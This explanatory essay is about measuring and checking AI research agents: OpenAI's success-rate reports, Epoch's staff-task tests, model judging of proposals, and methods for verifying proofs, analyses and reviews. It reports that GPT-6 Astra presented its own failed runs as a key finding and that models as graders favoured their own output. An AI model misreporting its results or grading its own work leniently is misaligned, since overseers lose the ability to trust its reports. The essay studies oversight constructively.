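OpenAI estimates how often its AI agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is the latest of these reports, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the main figures:

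| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | | 25% (August to mid-October) |

All four rows count only tasks that the agents completed without human intervention. The 46 per cent applies only to tasks of two to four hours, though it is sometimes taken for an overall success rate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

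A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how hard it is to measure success. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier can't decide about 30 tasks out of 100 and counts 35 of the other 70 as successes. The reported rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 65, even if the classifier made no mistakes. The uncertain tasks may well include many of the open-ended ones, since those are the hardest to judge. (OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October.)

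Researchers find the agents very useful despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. An agent that fails half the time can still be this useful if users notice most failures quickly, as they do when a program crashes.

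OpenAI's researchers were less happy with the agents' judgement, and some complained about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited people, but they said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

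*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items Epoch would use to assess an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count that score as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

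In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so someone choosing between them on that basis would not have expected this gap.

Epoch's tests are small and come from one organisation, but they show fast progress. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading score rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The second premise's "soon will be" could therefore come true for much of this work. But Epoch could tell that the charts were acceptable because its staff know what a good chart looks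 like.

### Can models do the judging?

If people lose the skill of judging research, AI models may not be able to take over, because those tested so far seem to judge it less well than people do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, with experts' choices as the standard. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

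With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. If each pair counts once, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 tests out of 20, so the best model's result is at the edge of what guessing could produce. A score somewhat below 50 per cent doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is harder to explain by luck.

The human figure also shows that the experts' choices are a weak standard. People disagreed with them on almost a quarter of the pairs, and the choices were themselves predictions about research nobody had yet done. A model that agreed with every choice would only have matched the experts' taste. To find out whether the preferred proposals were better, someone would have to fund both proposals in each pair and wait for the results.

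Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. A grader with that preference would overstate the success rate of AI research at a time when people could no longer notice the error.

### What can check each kind of output

"AI research output" covers things as different as a formal proof and a suggestion for what to study next. The standards available for them differ too:

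| Output | Standard | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement and the rules of logic | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Code with tests | The results the tests expect | Faults on untested inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Statistical analysis | The definitions of the calculations | Biased data, an unsuitable method, unreported attempts |
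| Literature review | The papers it cites | Important papers left out, and evidence given the wrong weight |
| Experimental design | Known requirements, such as sample size | An overlooked explanation for the result |
| Judgement of what is worth studying | Experts' opinions now, some results later | What the rejected projects would have found |

Machine-checked proofs require the least trust in whoever wrote them. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that a draft of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years, whereas one of the independent checkers checked the formal version in less than half an hour.

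Proofs in prose don't have this advantage. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released its large collection of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others that day.

People may still have to judge whether the definitions in a formal proof describe the right theory. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), Linford reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the formal version of an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of nuclear forces. The 1,147-page written proof had not been released. Judging the definitions requires knowledge of the physics, so readers without it have to rely on physicists whom OpenAI chose.

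In a statistical analysis, every calculation can be right and the result still misleading. Suppose an agent compares two groups in 20 independent ways when there is no real difference between them, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*

If the agent reports only the comparison that "worked", a reader can't detect this by recalculating the result, because the answer will be the same. The reader needs a complete log of what the agent tried, or a plan that someone fixed before seeing the data.

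Literature reviews are harder to check. When OpenAI published examples of GPT-5, now an old model, helping scientists, it warned that the model sometimes invented plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs. A database search can expose an invented citation, and a proof assistant can expose an invented proof, but refuting an invented biological mechanism may take an experiment.

There is even a way to estimate how many papers a review has missed, which ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers, a second finds 30, and 24 papers are in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all relevant papers, there are:

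*30 / 0.6 = 50*

Together the searches found 46 papers, so about four are missing. But this estimate assumes that the searches miss papers independently. Two runs of the same model may both miss the same obscure journal, which would make the estimate too low. The method also doesn't show whether any of the missing papers would have changed the conclusion.

Some requirements of an experimental design can be calculated. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 50 to 60 per cent, a trial needs just under 400 patients in each group. A statistics package can show that 40 per group is too few, but not that the patients in one group also had more experienced nurses. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

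### One data analysis from question to conclusion

In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Here is a simple analysis with the same mistake. The numbers are invented, apart from the 22 per cent. A researcher asks an agent which of two models, A and B, is better at logical reasoning. The agent chooses 500 puzzles, each with a single number as its answer, and limits every reply to 2,000 tokens. It runs both models and writes a script that compares their answers with the key:

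| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 345 | 45 | 110 |
| Model B | 375 | 125 | 0 |

The agent counts a missing answer as wrong, so A scores 69 per cent and B 75. It then tests whether luck could explain the difference. The models both solved or both failed 350 of the puzzles. Of the other 150, B alone solved 90 and A alone solved 60. If the models were equally good, each of these 150 puzzles would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The agent concludes that B is better at logical reasoning.

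The steps differ in what could show that they are wrong:

| Step | What can check it |
|---|---|
| Choose puzzles to represent "logical reasoning" | Judgement |
| Limit replies to 2,000 tokens | Judgement, or a rerun with a higher limit |
| Run the two models | A rerun |
| Compare the answers with the key | A specified tool, if the key is right |
| Count missing answers as wrong | Judgement |
| Calculate the scores and the 2 per cent | A specified tool |
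| Conclude that B reasons better | Judgement |

The analysis is reproducible, but its conclusion may still be false. The specified tools worked correctly, so anyone who reruns the script on the saved answers will get 69, 75 and 2 per cent again. Rerunning the models with the same limit will probably give similar figures too, because the limit will cut off A's longer answers again.

A rerun is useful if it changes the doubtful decision, which here is the limit on answer length. If A solves more than 30 of its 110 unfinished puzzles under a higher limit, it overtakes B. Leaving out the unfinished puzzles would be easier and would raise A's score to 88 per cent, but this could overstate A's ability, because the puzzles that need long answers may also be the hardest.

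Whether the agent made a mistake depends on why the researcher asked. If the researcher wants a model for a service that allows only 2,000 tokens per reply, missing answers count as failures, and B is the better choice. No statistical software could determine the researcher's purpose from the data.

Once people have noticed this kind of mistake, they can write a check for it and rely less on judgement. For example, a laboratory could require every script to report missing answers separately and to stop if they exceed 5 per cent. That would catch the same mistake again, but not a different one, such as testing B on puzzles that were in its training data.

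### Working rules and what they cost

Where a checker exists, it makes sense to check the result and not worry much about who or what produced it. This applies to formal proofs, matrix products and the arithmetic in a data analysis. Most of the work is in writing a specification and making sure it matches what was intended, though checking the largest proofs also takes substantial computing power.

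Where there is a truth to measure but no cheap checker, people can check a random sample. Suppose a model has copied 1,000 measurements out of published papers into a table, and comparing one with its source takes ten minutes. Checking all of them would take about 167 hours, and checking 60 would take ten. If 2 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong entry is:

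*1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70*

If all 60 are right, the researcher can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the table is wrong. That may be good enough for calculating an average but not for a table of drug doses, where one wrong entry could kill someone. For important results, the researcher should also repeat the work by a different method, as Hatton recommended for seismic software, because running the same model again may repeat the same mistake.

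Where neither a checker nor a measurement is available, someone has to be able to judge the work. This rule takes the most time to follow, because people keep that skill by using it. A research group might write one literature review in ten without AI and compare it with a model's. That review would take longer, but the group would learn what the model and its own members each miss.

Human checking is fallible too, and it is slow. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or almost 46 hours, per researcher per day in October. If reviewing an hour of an agent's work took ten minutes, reviewing all of it would take more than seven and a half hours, nearly the researcher's whole workday. Nobody can follow the third rule for everything, so people have to choose which conclusions are important enough to examine closely.

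People can at least measure fallibility. Software engineers have long done so by planting errors. Suppose a colleague puts 20 errors into a long report, and a reader who doesn't know where they are finds 12 of them, or 60 per cent, along with 9 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the report had about 15 genuine errors and about six remain. The same test would have revealed the drop in the earlier example, where the share of flaws readers noticed fell from 90 to 20 per cent while the model's apparent success rate rose.

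AI reviewers can take the test too, and in some areas they will do better than people, as they already have at finding bugs in proof assistants. A person who misses 40 per cent of the errors in a report and an AI reviewer that misses 30 per cent would together miss only 12 per cent if they miss errors independently, which is a reason to use both. An AI reviewer that shares the author's weaknesses would add much less, and a person is more likely to have different weaknesses.

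The rule about judgement also disadvantages people at the start of their careers. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Several of its teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has declined this year and one team has stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but interns also learn to judge research through well-defined tasks and failed experiments. A laboratory that wants experienced judges of research in ten years may therefore have to give people work that an agent would finish sooner.
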